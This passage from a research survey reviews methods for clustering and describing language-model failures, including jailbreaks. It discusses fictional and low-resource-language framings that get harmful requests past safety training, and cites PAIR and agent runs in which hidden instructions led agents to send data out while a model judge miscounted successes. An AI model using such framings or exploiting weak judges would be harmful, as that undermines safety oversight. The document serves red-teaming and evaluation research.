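Their failures came from a search that wrote new questions while the target model was answering them. It began with questions from five standard tests. At each step, GPT-5.2 wrote one new question, with web search and Python available for working out the right answer. In the "macro" mode, it saw a representative sample of the questions so far and had to write one on a different topic. In the "micro" mode, it took a single question and varied its details, such as the names in it. The search decided which question v to build on next with the score

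E(v) / N(v) + β √( ln N(u) / N(v) )

Here N(v) is the number of times the search has built on v, E(v) is how many of the resulting questions the target model got wrong, u is the question that v came from, and β is a constant. A question scores highly if its descendants often cause errors or if the search has rarely built on it. If β is 0.5 and N(u) is 12, a question with 6 errors in 10 attempts scores 0.85 and one with 1 error in 2 attempts scores 1.06, so the search would build on the less explored one. Each target model was tested on 500 new questions in all.

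GPT-5.2 compared each wrong answer with the right one and described the error. Questions on different subjects could then lie close together if the model answering them had made the same kind of mistake. HDBSCAN formed the clusters.

A language model described each cluster using a few failures near its centre and several at its edge, each edge failure paired with the most similar question that the target model had answered correctly. The central failures show the typical error. The pairs show where the errors stop, which should keep the description from being too broad. For instance, if every jailbreak in a cluster involved a fictional villain, a similar prompt with a fictional villain that the model refused would be evidence that "the user presents the request as fiction" is an incomplete description. The clusters in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* have no such contrasting examples.

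With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, HDBSCAN left 37.0% of the failures found by ProbeLLM as noise, compared with 60.9% for AutoDetect and 77.2% for PAIR. AutoDetect is an earlier system in which a model names weak topics and writes harder questions about them. PAIR is a jailbreak method that rewrites a prompt repeatedly until it works. It wasn't built to map failures, so Huang and colleagues include it only as a reference point.

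These differences may come more from the search than from the embedding. In the micro mode, GPT-5.2 writes many variants of one failing question, which would lie close together in almost any embedding and so easily form a cluster. AutoDetect wrote only three questions per topic in each round. Clustering the same set of failures with and without the error descriptions would separate the two effects. On other target models, ProbeLLM left between 31.7% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 50.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of failures as noise, outside any cluster.

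Huang and colleagues also had five people with computer science training check the clusters. Each person saw four failures from one cluster and one from another, and had to pick the odd one out. They were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that the clusters are coherent, but the test is also easy to pass if clusters differ by subject, as some clearly did. One cluster for GPT-5.2 centred on hyperfine splitting, a topic in spectroscopy, rather than on a type of error. Adding the error to the embedding seems to have reduced the influence of topic without removing it.

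Applying this method to safety failures raises a further difficulty. An arithmetic error can be described by how the model went wrong, but the plainest description of a response to a harmful request is "it answered", which is the same for every failure and adds nothing to the embedding. A more informative description would have to identify what got the request past the safety training. The tactics that GPT-4 extracted for WildTeaming are an attempt at this, but they are guesses made from the prompt alone. Describing how the model failed, such as by giving a warning and then complying, might also help to separate groups, although such a description could be checked only after the model had answered.

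### Grouping by which models fail

Saban's method relies mostly on pass and fail records rather than the text of the questions. If the same models fail on two questions, both may require the same ability, one those models lack, even if one question is about history and the other about programming.

Eighteen models answered questions from the six tests, and Saban kept the 1,253 questions that at least one of four strong models got wrong. Saban joined each question's 18 results to its text embedding, weighting the results 0.9 and the text 0.1, then reduced the combined data to 30 dimensions with UMAP and clustered it with HDBSCAN. This gave 25 clusters and left only 3.0% of the questions out as noise, and 86.7% of the clusters mixed questions from more than one test. GPT-5.4 named each cluster from the five questions nearest its centre.

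The usual measure of cluster separation is the silhouette. For one item, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the score for a clustering is the average over all items. The score is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. Saban's 25 clusters score 0.119, so a typical question is only about 12% closer to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

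Saban ran a permutation test to check whether this modest silhouette score could be due to chance. The test used a rerun with 23 clusters and a silhouette of 0.140. It kept the cluster assignments fixed and shuffled each model's results across the questions 1,000 times, which preserved each model's overall pass rate but removed any tendency of models to fail on the same questions. The shuffled data had an average silhouette of −0.085 with a standard deviation of 0.011, and no shuffle reached 0.140.

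The test is weak because HDBSCAN chose the assignments to fit the real data, so they were bound to fit shuffled data worse. A stricter test would cluster each shuffled data set afresh and compare the best silhouette scores, but Saban decided against this because of the computation required. The result does show that models tend to fail on the same questions, but this would also happen if some questions were harder than others, so it doesn't show that there are 25 kinds of failure.

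Models can also appear to fail together because the scoring is faulty. In Saban's data, 491 of 500 basic Python exercises were failed by at least one of the four strong models, and GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the questions in a cluster about writing Python functions. Much older models solve most exercises of this kind, so the automatic checker is more likely at fault than the models. A broken checker marks every model wrong on the same questions, and the method then groups those questions. Any safety team that grouped prompts this way would face the same risk from errors by its judge.

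The clusters helped estimate a new model's weaknesses from few questions. Saban left out one model at a time, rebuilt the clusters from the other 17, and tried to rank the clusters by how badly the missing model did on them. With 50 questions spread over the clusters, the estimated ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.81 with the true one (1 is the same order, 0 is no relation). Choosing 50 questions at random gave 0.34, and spreading them over the six tests gave 0.64. A sample that covers every cluster has a natural advantage in ranking clusters, but with 100 questions, spreading over the tests did slightly better, at 0.76 against 0.74.

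Saban also applied the idea to safety failures, though on a tiny scale. In 630 recorded runs, an AI agent with access to a code sandbox received a task containing hidden instructions to send data out. The runs covered nine combinations of three attack types and three target models. For each combination, Saban recorded how often a model judge rated the attack successful and how often the agent actually ran the network command. Clustering the nine combinations by these two rates into three groups gave a silhouette score of 0.71, higher than for two or four groups.

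In one group, the judge reported success in 73% to 100% of runs, but the agents had only written out what the script would do and had never run the command. Another group consisted of Claude Sonnet 4.6 facing the two attacks that split the harmful action into steps. The judge reported no successes for either attack, but in one of them the agent had run the command in 9 of 30 runs and flagged the instruction in the other 21. The judge therefore both counted successes that hadn't happened and missed ones that had. Nine data points can't support much of a taxonomy, but plotting the judge's verdicts against real outcomes takes little work and would catch many false categories.

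### How many clusters, and do they last?

The number of clusters in each study came from a choice that the researchers made, directly or indirectly.

| Work | What went into the embedding | What set the number | Clusters | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Words of each failing question | k-means, k = 100 | 100 | None possible |
| *WILDTEAMING at Scale* | Definition of each tactic | Similarity threshold of 0.75 | 5,688 | Not applicable |
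| Huang and colleagues | Question and error description | HDBSCAN settings | 10 to 19 for four target models | 31.7% to 50.5% for five target models |
| Saban | Results of 18 models, plus a little text | HDBSCAN settings and later splitting | 25 | 3.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | Words of each failure description | k-means, k = 16 | 16 | None possible |

Unlike many researchers, Sun and colleagues state how they chose the number of clusters, k. They used the smallest k at which each cluster was dominated by one of their three puzzle families, because larger values only split clusters within a single type of task. The rule is clear and repeatable, but it forces the clusters to follow topic. A mistake that models make equally often in all three families could never have its own cluster, because the rule requires raising k until that cluster breaks up.

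Huang and colleagues found that target models with higher error rates had more clusters, with a correlation of 0.864 over 12 models, and took this as a sign that the count measures how varied a model's failures are. Part of the correlation is automatic, because every model faced the same number of questions. A weaker model therefore produced more failures, and HDBSCAN finds more dense regions when there are more points. The number of failures doesn't fully determine the count, though. Mistral's small models of September 2023 and December 2025 had error rates of 81% and 57%, yet each had 16 clusters, while two models released between them had 20 and 19. The count also depended on which model wrote the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 6 clusters when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 11 when Llama 3.3 70B did.

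A cluster that disappears when a setting changes is a poor basis for a failure category. Huang and colleagues tested for this by varying HDBSCAN's two main settings, each over five values. For every pair of failures that landed in the same cluster under at least one combination of settings, they measured the fraction of combinations in which the pair stayed together. The average was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on the target model. They call this consistently high, which seems fair for 0.82, but at 0.55 these pairs are separated or end up as noise in almost half of the combinations on average.

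Saban's strongest stability result is an agreement of 0.99, where 1 means identical clusters, over 50 random resamples of the questions. But the embedding stayed the same throughout, and the choices made in building it affected the clusters much more. Twelve of the 18 models had no results on three of the tests, so 55.2% of the table was empty. Filling each gap with the model's average gave the 25 clusters, filling the gaps with zeros gave 10, and leaving them unfilled gave 13. The silhouette scores for the last two were also far higher, at 0.774 and 0.562.

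Other parts of Saban's account are hard to reconcile. Saban reports using silhouette scores to choose the weight on the text, but the chosen weight of 0.1 scored 0.119, while a weight of 0.3 scored 0.28 with 14 clusters. An appendix lists 9 clusters before the final splitting step, and the only split described divides one cluster of 278 questions in two, which would give 10 clusters, not 25. The number 25 therefore seems to reflect one set of choices. The bootstrap resampled the data but kept those choices fixed, so it can't show how much they affect the result.

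High silhouette scores can mislead too. Saban clustered 363 multi-turn conversations by whether each of five models passed, and the six clusters had a silhouette score of 0.92. Five yes-or-no results allow only 32 patterns, so many conversations have identical results and lie at zero distance from each other, which raises the score. The largest cluster contains the 162 conversations on which all five models failed.

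### Rules against empty names

A language model asked to name a cluster will usually produce a name, even if the cluster's members have nothing in common, and the name is often so general that it fits every cluster. Sun and colleagues tried to prevent such general names by forbidding certain words, including "verify", "communicate" and "calculation". They feared that otherwise every failed spatial puzzle would end up under "verification".

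The list of banned words worked only partly. One of the 16 names, "failed to verify triangle existence", contains a banned word, and nine others express the same idea with "confirm", "check" or "validation", as in "failed weight confirmation" and "assumed pairs without validation". The names differ mostly in the puzzle they mention (weights, walls, triangles, word fits). Banning words can therefore make a model more specific about the subject without making it more specific about the failure.

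A better check is whether someone else can use the name. Saban had a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, judge whether questions sampled from an earlier version with 15 clusters matched their cluster's name. It judged that 54.7% of the questions matched overall, with 93.3% for clusters about arithmetic and 30.0% for the pieces of the largest cluster. Saban argues that this matters little because the clusters help to diagnose models whatever their names. That is true for diagnosis, where the program knows which cluster each question belongs to, but a safety team needs the name to sort new prompts, and a name that fits half of its own cluster will lead the team to select the wrong ones.

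Huang and colleagues had people rate each cluster's description against sample failures from that cluster. The average scores out of 5 were 4.27 for faithfulness, 4.37 for specificity and 4.47 for usefulness. Because raters saw only failures from the cluster, they could not tell whether a description also fitted thousands of questions that the model answers correctly.

Sun and colleagues eventually replaced their clusters with yes-or-no questions. They read the 16 names and sample conversations, and sorted the clusters into four stages at which a conversation can go wrong, such as making a claim that neither model's information supports. A model judge then answered one question per stage for every conversation without seeing the clusters, and four experts answered the same questions for 100 conversations. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.67 and 0.73 for the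 judge and the experts' majority on three of the stages, and 0.51 on the fourth. The experts agreed less among themselves on unsupported claims (0.40) because they differed on what counted as unsupported. The questions are still about the conversation rather than the input, so they can't be used to predict a failure. But they meet the other requirement for a failure category, since anyone can apply them to a single new case and measure how often people disagree.

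## How does a language model describe what failing prompts share?

Clustering groups the failing prompts first and names the groups afterwards. A researcher can also search directly for a description, by comparing a set of inputs on which the target model failed with a set on which it passed and looking for a statement that is true far more often in the failing set. A language model called the proposer suggests candidate statements from samples of both sets. A validator, usually another language model, then checks each candidate against many more inputs.

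Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) set out this method in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. They used ordinary text collections such as film reviews and news, but the steps would be the same for failing prompts.

### Proposing candidates

The proposer was OpenAI's GPT-3, whose prompt had room for only five texts from each set. Five random texts can mislead, because some failing prompts lack the feature that most of them share and some passing prompts have it. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model to predict which set a text came from, and ranked the texts by its confidence. They drew samples from the top 5%, the top 20% and all the texts. For each pool they made ten GPT-3 prompts with different samples and had GPT-3 complete each one twice, which gave 60 candidate descriptions.

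Each prompt listed the two groups of texts and ended with the unfinished sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", which GPT-3 completed. Without constraints, it tended to write something like "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This makes two claims, and the one about group 0 isn't true or false of a single text. To prevent this, Zhong and colleagues blocked words such as "group" and cut each completion at the first comma or full stop.

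They also trained GPT-3 for the task. They wrote 302 descriptions with its help, used it to generate texts that fit them, and paid crowdworkers to remove the texts that didn't. They then trained GPT-3 to recover each description from five texts that fit it and five that didn't.

### Scoring candidates

The 2022 validator was a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. Given one text from each set, it answered whether the candidate description was more true of one than of the other. Zhong and colleagues repeated the question with the texts swapped to cancel any tendency to answer yes. They did this for 400 random pairs per candidate and kept the five best.

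Their 2023 successor to this system uses a simpler score. For a description h,

V(h) = (share of failing inputs for which h is true) − (share of passing inputs for which h is true)

This difference score runs from −1 to 1, and a description that is equally common in both sets scores 0. It ranks descriptions in the same order as the pairwise score if each description is plainly true or false of each text. Suppose a description h is true of a share p of failing inputs and a share q of passing ones. A random pair then supports h with probability p(1 − q), contradicts it with probability q(1 − p), and is otherwise a tie. If a tie counts as half, the pairwise score is ½(1 + p − q), which increases with p − q.

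This invented example has five failing prompts and two possible sets of passing prompts. Each entry lists only what the prompt asks for.

| Failing prompts | Harmful requests that the model refused | Harmless requests that it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a neighbour's lock, as a scene in a novel | Breaking a neighbour's lock | A bread recipe |
| Forging a prescription, in a film script with a villain | Forging a prescription | A bedtime story about a rabbit |
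| A scam email, as part of a short story | A blackmail letter, as part of a short story | A summary of a report |
| A burglary plan, in a play with a villain | A burglary plan | A scene for a school play |
| Buying stolen bank cards, in Zulu | Buying stolen bank cards | A menu translated into French |

Four descriptions then get these scores:

| Description | True of failing | True of refused | Score against refused | True of harmless | Score against harmless |
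|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user presents the request as fiction | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.6 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |
| The request involves a villain | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.4 | 0 of 5 | 0.4 |
| The request is in Zulu | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.2 | 0 of 5 | 0.2 |
| The user asks for help with a crime | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 | 0 of 5 | 1.0 |

When the five failing requests are compared with refused ones, the description "the user presents the request as fiction" scores highest. When they are compared with harmless requests, "the user asks for help with a crime" gets a perfect score, but it doesn't help a developer understand why the model answered these five requests and refused the others.

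The difference score is coverage minus the share of passing inputs that the description also matches, so descriptions that are too broad or too narrow score low. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 prompts, "the user presents the request as fiction" scores 0.34 and "the user wants a piece of writing" scores 0.08. The description about a play set in a lighthouse scores 0.01, although it had by far the highest lift.

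The score doesn't measure how often the model fails on prompts that match a description, because that also depends on how common failures are overall. A description that is true of 80% of failing prompts and 20% of passing ones scores 0.6 whatever the overall failure rate. If the model fails on half of all prompts, it fails on 80% of the matching ones, but if it fails on 4% of all prompts, it fails on about 14% of the matching ones (0.8 × 0.04 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.96)). Anyone using the description as a warning also needs to know the failure rate among matching prompts.

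### How well the 2022 system worked

Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 54 classification tasks that already had human-written descriptions of what the positive examples share. They rated the top five candidates for each task without knowing which version of the system had produced them.

| Proposer and validator | Tasks with a description close to the human one |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, untrained, no validator | 4 (7%) |
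| The same, with the validator | 17 (31%) |
| The same, with the validator and a trained proposer | 33 (61%) |
| GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, trained, with the validator | 41 (76%) |

The validator alone raised the number of successes from 4 to 17, so most of the small model's good candidates had been hidden among bad ones. Five tries per task is generous, though. When only the top candidate counted, the best system came close on 32 tasks (59%).

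Two of the best system's six complete misses were probably not mistakes. For one of them, the data set was supposed to separate subjective sentences from objective ones, and the system described the two sides as film reviews and plot summaries. Zhong and colleagues checked the paper that introduced the data set and found that its sentences did come from film reviews and plot summaries. Several later papers had used it as a test of subjectivity without noticing this.

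### D5: a stated goal and a test for luck

*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a successor system called D5. Its main addition is a goal, which the user writes in ordinary language and the system includes in the proposer's prompt. The goal is needed because a valid description can still be useless. If someone compares high-scoring essays with low-scoring ones to learn about writing style, "achieves higher scores" has the highest possible validity but doesn't describe style. A safety researcher might write that they want to know how the framing of a harmful request gets it past safety training, regardless of topic. That goal should steer the proposer away from "asks for help with a crime".

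To test the effect of the goal, Zhong and colleagues sampled 400 candidates for 100 problems, half of them proposed with the goal and half without. Three of the researchers rated the candidates' relevance without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the candidates proposed with the goal directly relevant and 12% irrelevant, compared with 52% and 32% of those proposed without it. The effect was much smaller when crowdworkers did the rating. On a scale from 0 to 2, the researchers' average ratings were 1.68 with the goal and 1.20 without it, while the crowdworkers' were 1.56 and 1.44. The two groups' ratings hardly correlated (0.10).

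D5 also changed how texts are sampled for the proposer. Each prompt holds up to 25 texts from each set, chosen so that no single word appears much more often in one sample than in the other (at most six more times with 25 texts). This keeps the proposer from describing differences in word frequency that a simpler program could find. On failures like those of Perez and colleagues, where the search had filled the questions with the word "invisible", the rule would push the proposer to describe other shared features. It could also hide a trigger that really is a single word.

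D5 applies its validator to each text separately. The validator is a version of Google's Flan-T5 that Zhong and colleagues trained on 3,138 crowdworker ratings of whether a description fits a text. For each candidate, D5 computes the difference score from the validator's outputs and runs a t-test. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the description were no more common in one set than the other. D5 drops every candidate with a p-value above 0.001. The usual threshold of 0.05 would be too lax, because about three of every 60 useless candidates would pass by chance.

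Zhong and colleagues ran D5 on 675 problems, ranging from airline reviews to the errors of language models, and it returned 3,296 descriptions. Checking them all with people would have cost too much, so they picked 21 that looked relevant and likely to hold up, and paid crowdworkers about $1,500 to judge them on texts that D5 hadn't used. They kept 13 after applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which corrects for testing many descriptions at once and aims to keep false discoveries below 10% of those reported. The procedure allows the thirteenth smallest of 21 p-values to be at most 0.10 × 13/21, or 0.062. The weakest of the 13 had 0.070, so 12 seems the safer count. The guarantee covers only the 21 hand-picked descriptions, not the other 3,275.

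The validator gave all 13 descriptions a higher difference score than the crowdworkers did, averaging about 0.29 compared with 0.12. Some of that gap is expected, because D5 had selected the descriptions for scoring well on the texts that the validator judged. The validator's ranking of the descriptions was more reliable than the size of its scores, which had a correlation of 0.71 with the crowdworkers' scores.

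Statistical significance is also easy to get with large sets. The average set in these problems held about 17,000 texts, and D5 kept one description that scored only 0.09 from the validator and 0.03 from people. A safety team with thousands of failing prompts would likewise find many descriptions that are certainly more common among failures but hardly help to predict whether a prompt will fail. With small sets, real differences can fail to reach significance. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, reused the method to describe sentences for which a language model's activations predict people's brain responses badly, comparing 100 such sentences with 100 well-predicted ones. In one of their two data sets, only one of the top ten descriptions had a p-value below 0.05.

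D5 was still weak at finding differences by itself. Even its best version, with GPT-4 as the proposer, recovered a planted difference in only 27% of synthetic problems.

### Descriptions as the parameters of a model

The proposer-validator method scores each candidate description separately, so its top five may all express the same idea. In the invented set, "the request involves a villain" scores 0.4 against refused requests, but every villain appears in a piece of fiction, so this description adds little once a developer knows about the fiction. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by choosing several descriptions together, as the parameters of one statistical model.

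Their classification model could be applied to failures directly. Write ⟦φ⟧(x) for 1 if description φ is true of input x and 0 if it is false. For two classes, failing and passing, the model amounts to

log-odds that x fails = w₁⟦φ₁⟧(x) + w₂⟦φ₂⟧(x) + … + w_K⟦φ_K⟧(x)

The user sets the number of descriptions, K, and the fitting procedure looks for the descriptions φ and weights w that best predict which inputs fail. A large positive weight means that a description is associated with failure after accounting for the other descriptions.

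The weights are easy to fit, but the descriptions are sentences, and nobody can nudge a sentence slightly to see whether the fit improves. Zhong and colleagues get round this in four steps:

1. They replace each description with a vector in the embedding space. The closer an input's embedding lies to the vector, the "truer" the not-yet-written description is of that input. Vectors can be nudged, so ordinary optimisation finds good ones.
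2. They sort a sample of inputs by closeness to the vector and prompt a language model to describe what the inputs near the top end have in common.
3. A validator marks each candidate as true or false of the sampled inputs. They keep the five candidates whose answers correlate best with the vector.
4. They remove whichever description contributes least, fit a new vector in its place with the others fixed, and turn that vector into words. They repeat this ten times.

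This method uses statistics to choose which direction matters, so the language model only has to describe it. In D5, the language model also has to find the difference itself from a few dozen texts.

The classification model was tested on 5,000 news articles in 20 classes, each defined by a topic, a place and a language. Prompting a language model for descriptions gave an F1 score of 0.51. The full method scored 0.73, or 0.68 when it tried random candidates instead of those that matched a vector, so much of the gain came from the validator and from repeatedly replacing the weakest description. On five clustering tasks, the average scores were 0.27 for prompting, 0.56 for the method without the vectors and 0.64 for the full method. The planted categories were clear-cut, such as "is sports-related", and jailbreak tactics are likely to be harder to describe.

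On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two language models and pick the better one. In an application close to failure analysis, Zhong and colleagues fitted the model with K = 3 to predict when these users preferred Llama-3-70B over Claude 3 Opus. Llama did better when the user "asks an open-ended or thought-provoking question" and worse on technical questions and prompts containing code. The website's operators had reached the same conclusion by hand. The same method would search for failure categories if it were fitted to predict when a judge marks an answer as a failure, instead of when users prefer the other answer.

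The method is slow because the validator has to check every candidate against every input. Sorting 1,024 user queries into categories took about 100 candidates, and so roughly 100,000 calls to a commercial model. Some categories still overlapped. Two of the six top-level ones, for writing help and for feedback, had the same user query as their example. Because the formula adds up the weights, it can't directly represent two features that have an effect only in combination, such as fiction in a low-resource language, unless the proposer happens to put both into one description.

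### Proposers built on sparse autoencoders

A language model that proposes descriptions from 25 texts can miss features that don't appear in them. Another method is to fix a very long list of possible features in advance and count how often each one appears in every text.

A sparse autoencoder can supply the list. This small neural network turns an embedding x into a much longer list of numbers, a = σ(Wx + b). It is trained to rebuild x from a as closely as possible, using a second set of weights, and is penalised for using many non-zero numbers at once. Because only a few numbers are active for each text, each one, called a feature, tends to stand for one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs.

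Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) turned this into a method called HypotheSAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. They train the autoencoder on text embeddings, select the features that best predict an outcome, and then have a language model name each selected feature. They can select the features with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero and so leaves a short list. To get a name, they give the language model texts in which the feature is strongly active and texts in which it is inactive.

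Movva and colleagues applied the method to partisan differences in US congressional speeches and to headlines that attract readers. On synthetic data, its F1 score was at least 0.06 higher than those of the methods they compared it with, a modest gain. For failing prompts, the outcome would be whether the judge marked a failure.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation* takes the idea a step further.

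*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adds covariates to feature selection. A covariate is a known property of each text, such as its topic, that the researcher wants to hold constant. Holding topic constant matters for failing prompts because a pattern can reverse between topics. Suppose a fictional framing raises the failure rate from 5% to 25% on requests about crime and lowers it from 25% to 5% on requests for medical advice. If both topics are equally common, the overall failure rate is 15% with or without fiction, and a method that ignores topic will find no effect of fiction.

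Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an autoencoder with 65,536 features that the company Goodfire had trained on the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They ran each text through Llama, even if another model wrote it, and recorded which features became active anywhere in the text. They compared two sets of texts using the difference score, which is the share of texts with a feature in one set minus the share in the other. They then relabeled the 200 features with the largest differences, had a language model condense the labels into at most ten descriptions, and had a judge model check each description on every text.

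A language model that read pairs of texts and listed how they differed cost two to eight times as much as the autoencoder, and its descriptions had smaller differences on average after the judge's check. The autoencoder also tended to give narrower descriptions, such as asking a clarifying question, while the language model gave broad ones like "flawed reasoning", which are harder for a validator to check.

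Another of their tests is relevant to rare failures. They hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder's feature counts revealed the combinations, whereas a language model given all 1,000 texts found them in some orderings but not others.

The features can also help when prompts cluster by topic. Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money or time, even when the instructions asked for reasoning style. When they kept only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning", the clusters followed the style of the solution instead. These clusters were less distinct. Using only the descriptions, a language model assigned 55% to 75% of the texts to the right cluster, compared with 42% to 98% for ordinary embeddings.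 For failing prompts, one could keep only the features about framing, language or role-play.

Only 61,521 of the autoencoder's 65,536 features have descriptions, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because Goodfire removed many harmful ones. Features for the topics of harmful requests may therefore be missing, although features for framing might remain. The service also accepted at most 2,048 tokens (word pieces) per text, which rules out long jailbreaks. More generally, the method can only find differences that the autoencoder has features for, and which features it has depends on its training data.

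Sparse autoencoders have disappointed researchers in other uses. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that they may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but argue that they are especially good at finding unknown ones. By that reasoning, an autoencoder would be a poor choice for detecting fictional framing once someone has described it, but a better one for listing candidate features that nobody has thought of. Peng and colleagues suggest using autoencoders for auditing and safety, but the experiments on speeches, headlines and mathematics solutions don't show how well they work on jailbreaks.

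### Typical faults in the descriptions

All these methods end with a language model writing a sentence, and the sentences go wrong in similar ways.

Many of the proposed descriptions are vague. A validator would have trouble deciding whether "mentions people" is true of "I woke up this morning", an example that Zhong and colleagues gave in 2023. When a description is vague, small changes in its wording can change its score. Zhou and colleagues' top ten for one data set included "involve complex sentence structures or grammar", with a score of 0.250 (p = 0.015), and "have complex sentence structures", with a score of 0.175 (p = 0.081). Only the first is significant at the usual threshold. In 2024, Zhong and colleagues told the proposer to avoid phrases such as "is surprising", because people disagree about what is surprising.

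Some descriptions apply only to a whole set of texts. When D5's proposer compared popular slang definitions with unpopular ones, it wrote that the popular ones were "more likely to include slang or colloquial terms", which can't be true of a single definition. D5 uses a program to detect comparatives, then has GPT-3 rewrite the description, in this case as "includes slang or colloquial terms". This step misses some cases. When D5 compared reviews of two airlines, the proposer wrote "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". No review of the other airline could match this, even if its staff were just as rude, so the description gets a high score for naming the airline. A description of failing prompts that mentions their source log or the attack method that produced them would have the same flaw.

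Sometimes a one-sentence description contains two claims. One of Zhou and colleagues' descriptions was that the sentences are emotionally charged, and that this makes their tone hard for language models to interpret. The second claim is a theory about the cause. A validator that answers yes has probably checked only whether a sentence is emotional, but a reader may take the score as support for the theory too. Cutting the description at the first comma, as the 2022 system did, removes the theory, but it would also remove a condition from a category that needs two.

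A poor choice of passing examples is harder to fix, because the description may look fine. In the invented set, changing the passing prompts raised the score of "the user asks for help with a crime" from 0 to 1.0. A validator can't catch this, since the score is correct for the sets it was given. A stated goal helps only if the passing set contains examples that differ from the failures in the way the goal specifies. The most informative passing prompts are probably those closest to the failures, which is why Huang and colleagues paired failures at the edge of a cluster with similar questions that the model had answered correctly. For jailbreaks, a researcher could go further and send the same harmful request with and without each framing. Both sets would then cover the same topics, so any description that scored well would have to be about the framing.

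## Can a search look for failure categories directly?

Clustering and the proposer-validator method both need a collection of failures before they can start. A search can instead start with descriptions. It takes a candidate description such as "the request is in Russian and asks for a city's drawbacks", has a language model write prompts that fit it, sends them to the target model and scores the answers. It then uses the scores to choose the next candidates.

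Searching for failure categories directly can take far fewer prompts when failures are rare. In a hypothetical case, one user prompt in 100,000 fits some description, and the target model fails on 30% of those. A tester sending ordinary prompts would need about 333,000 of them to see one such failure, and many more before a clustering program could find a group. Sixteen prompts written to fit the description would produce about five failures, but the tester would first have to find that description, which is difficult.

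An earlier method, *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), searches for attack prompts to fill categories fixed in advance, each combining a type of harm with a style of attack. It can show which of these categories a model is weak in, but it can't find a category that its designers left out. Methods published in 2026 vary the category descriptions.

### Generating categories and prompts

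*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for types of prompt that make a model break rules about its character. The rules are 12 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Some concern safety, such as not supporting illegal behaviour, but others don't, such as not implying that the assistant has a body. Each type of prompt, or category, is described by a short text made of sentences called attributes, for example "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles."

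The researchers wanted prompts that real users might send, so they collected 1.4 million opening messages from public data, mostly the chat logs WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote ten attributes for each message, covering its content, tone and format. The researchers combined these into categories of one to four attributes and used the resulting data to train two copies of an open model with 8 billion parameters. One copy, the category generator, writes categories in roughly the proportions found in the data. The other, the query generator, writes a prompt to fit a given category.

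They also trained a reward model for each principle, which gives an answer a higher score the worse it violates the principle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote answers ranging from good to bad, GPT-4.1-Mini picked the worse of two, and the reward model learned to reproduce these choices. If two answers differ in score by d, the probability that the judge would call the higher-scoring one worse is

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

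A gap of 2 therefore means 88%. Only gaps between scores are meaningful on this scale, so a score isn't a failure rate, and a 5 for one principle can't be compared with a 5 for another. A category's score is the average over 16 prompts, with one answer to each.

The easiest way for the search to score highly is to find a category in which users openly ask for bad behaviour. Rahn and colleagues therefore trained a filter model that rates how innocent a prompt is. A prompt rated below a threshold gets the lowest possible score, whatever the answer. A low threshold lets the search return jailbreaks, and a high one limits it to failures that an unsuspecting user might encounter.

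### Two search algorithms

Category-Level RL applies reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to the category generator. In each round the generator writes eight pairs of categories, and the algorithm scores all 16. For a pair c₁ and c₂ with scores R(c₁) and R(c₂), it changes the generator's weights in the direction

½ · (R(c₁) − R(c₂)) · ∇[log p(c₁) − log p(c₂)]

where p(c) is the probability that the generator writes category c. The higher-scoring category of the pair becomes more likely relative to the other, and a larger gap gives a larger change. The weights of the query generator stay fixed, which is meant to keep the prompts varied and natural.

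For this training, Rahn and colleagues used the highest of a category's 16 scores instead of the average because this produced categories with better average scores. One likely reason is that a single bad answer shows a category is worth refining, even when most of its prompts still get good answers.

Query-Category Iteration trains nothing. It keeps a pool of the five prompts that have drawn the worst answers so far and repeats these steps:

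1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads the five prompts with their answers and scores, and writes five attributes that the prompts share.
2. A program builds 200 categories from random subsets of those attributes, 40 of each size from one to five. It adds 40 random categories from the category generator.
3. The query generator writes one prompt per category, and the reward model scores the target model's answers.
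4. The pool keeps the five highest-scoring prompts, old or new.

The first step resembles the proposer's task, but Claude sees only high-scoring prompts, with no passing ones to compare them to. The subsets partly make up for this, because a prompt without the attribute "asks for a numbered list" can enter the pool if it scores as well as the others, and the attribute may then disappear from the next description. Each search depended heavily on its starting point, so Rahn and colleagues ran 15 in parallel and took the best category from any of them.

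### Comparison with random sampling

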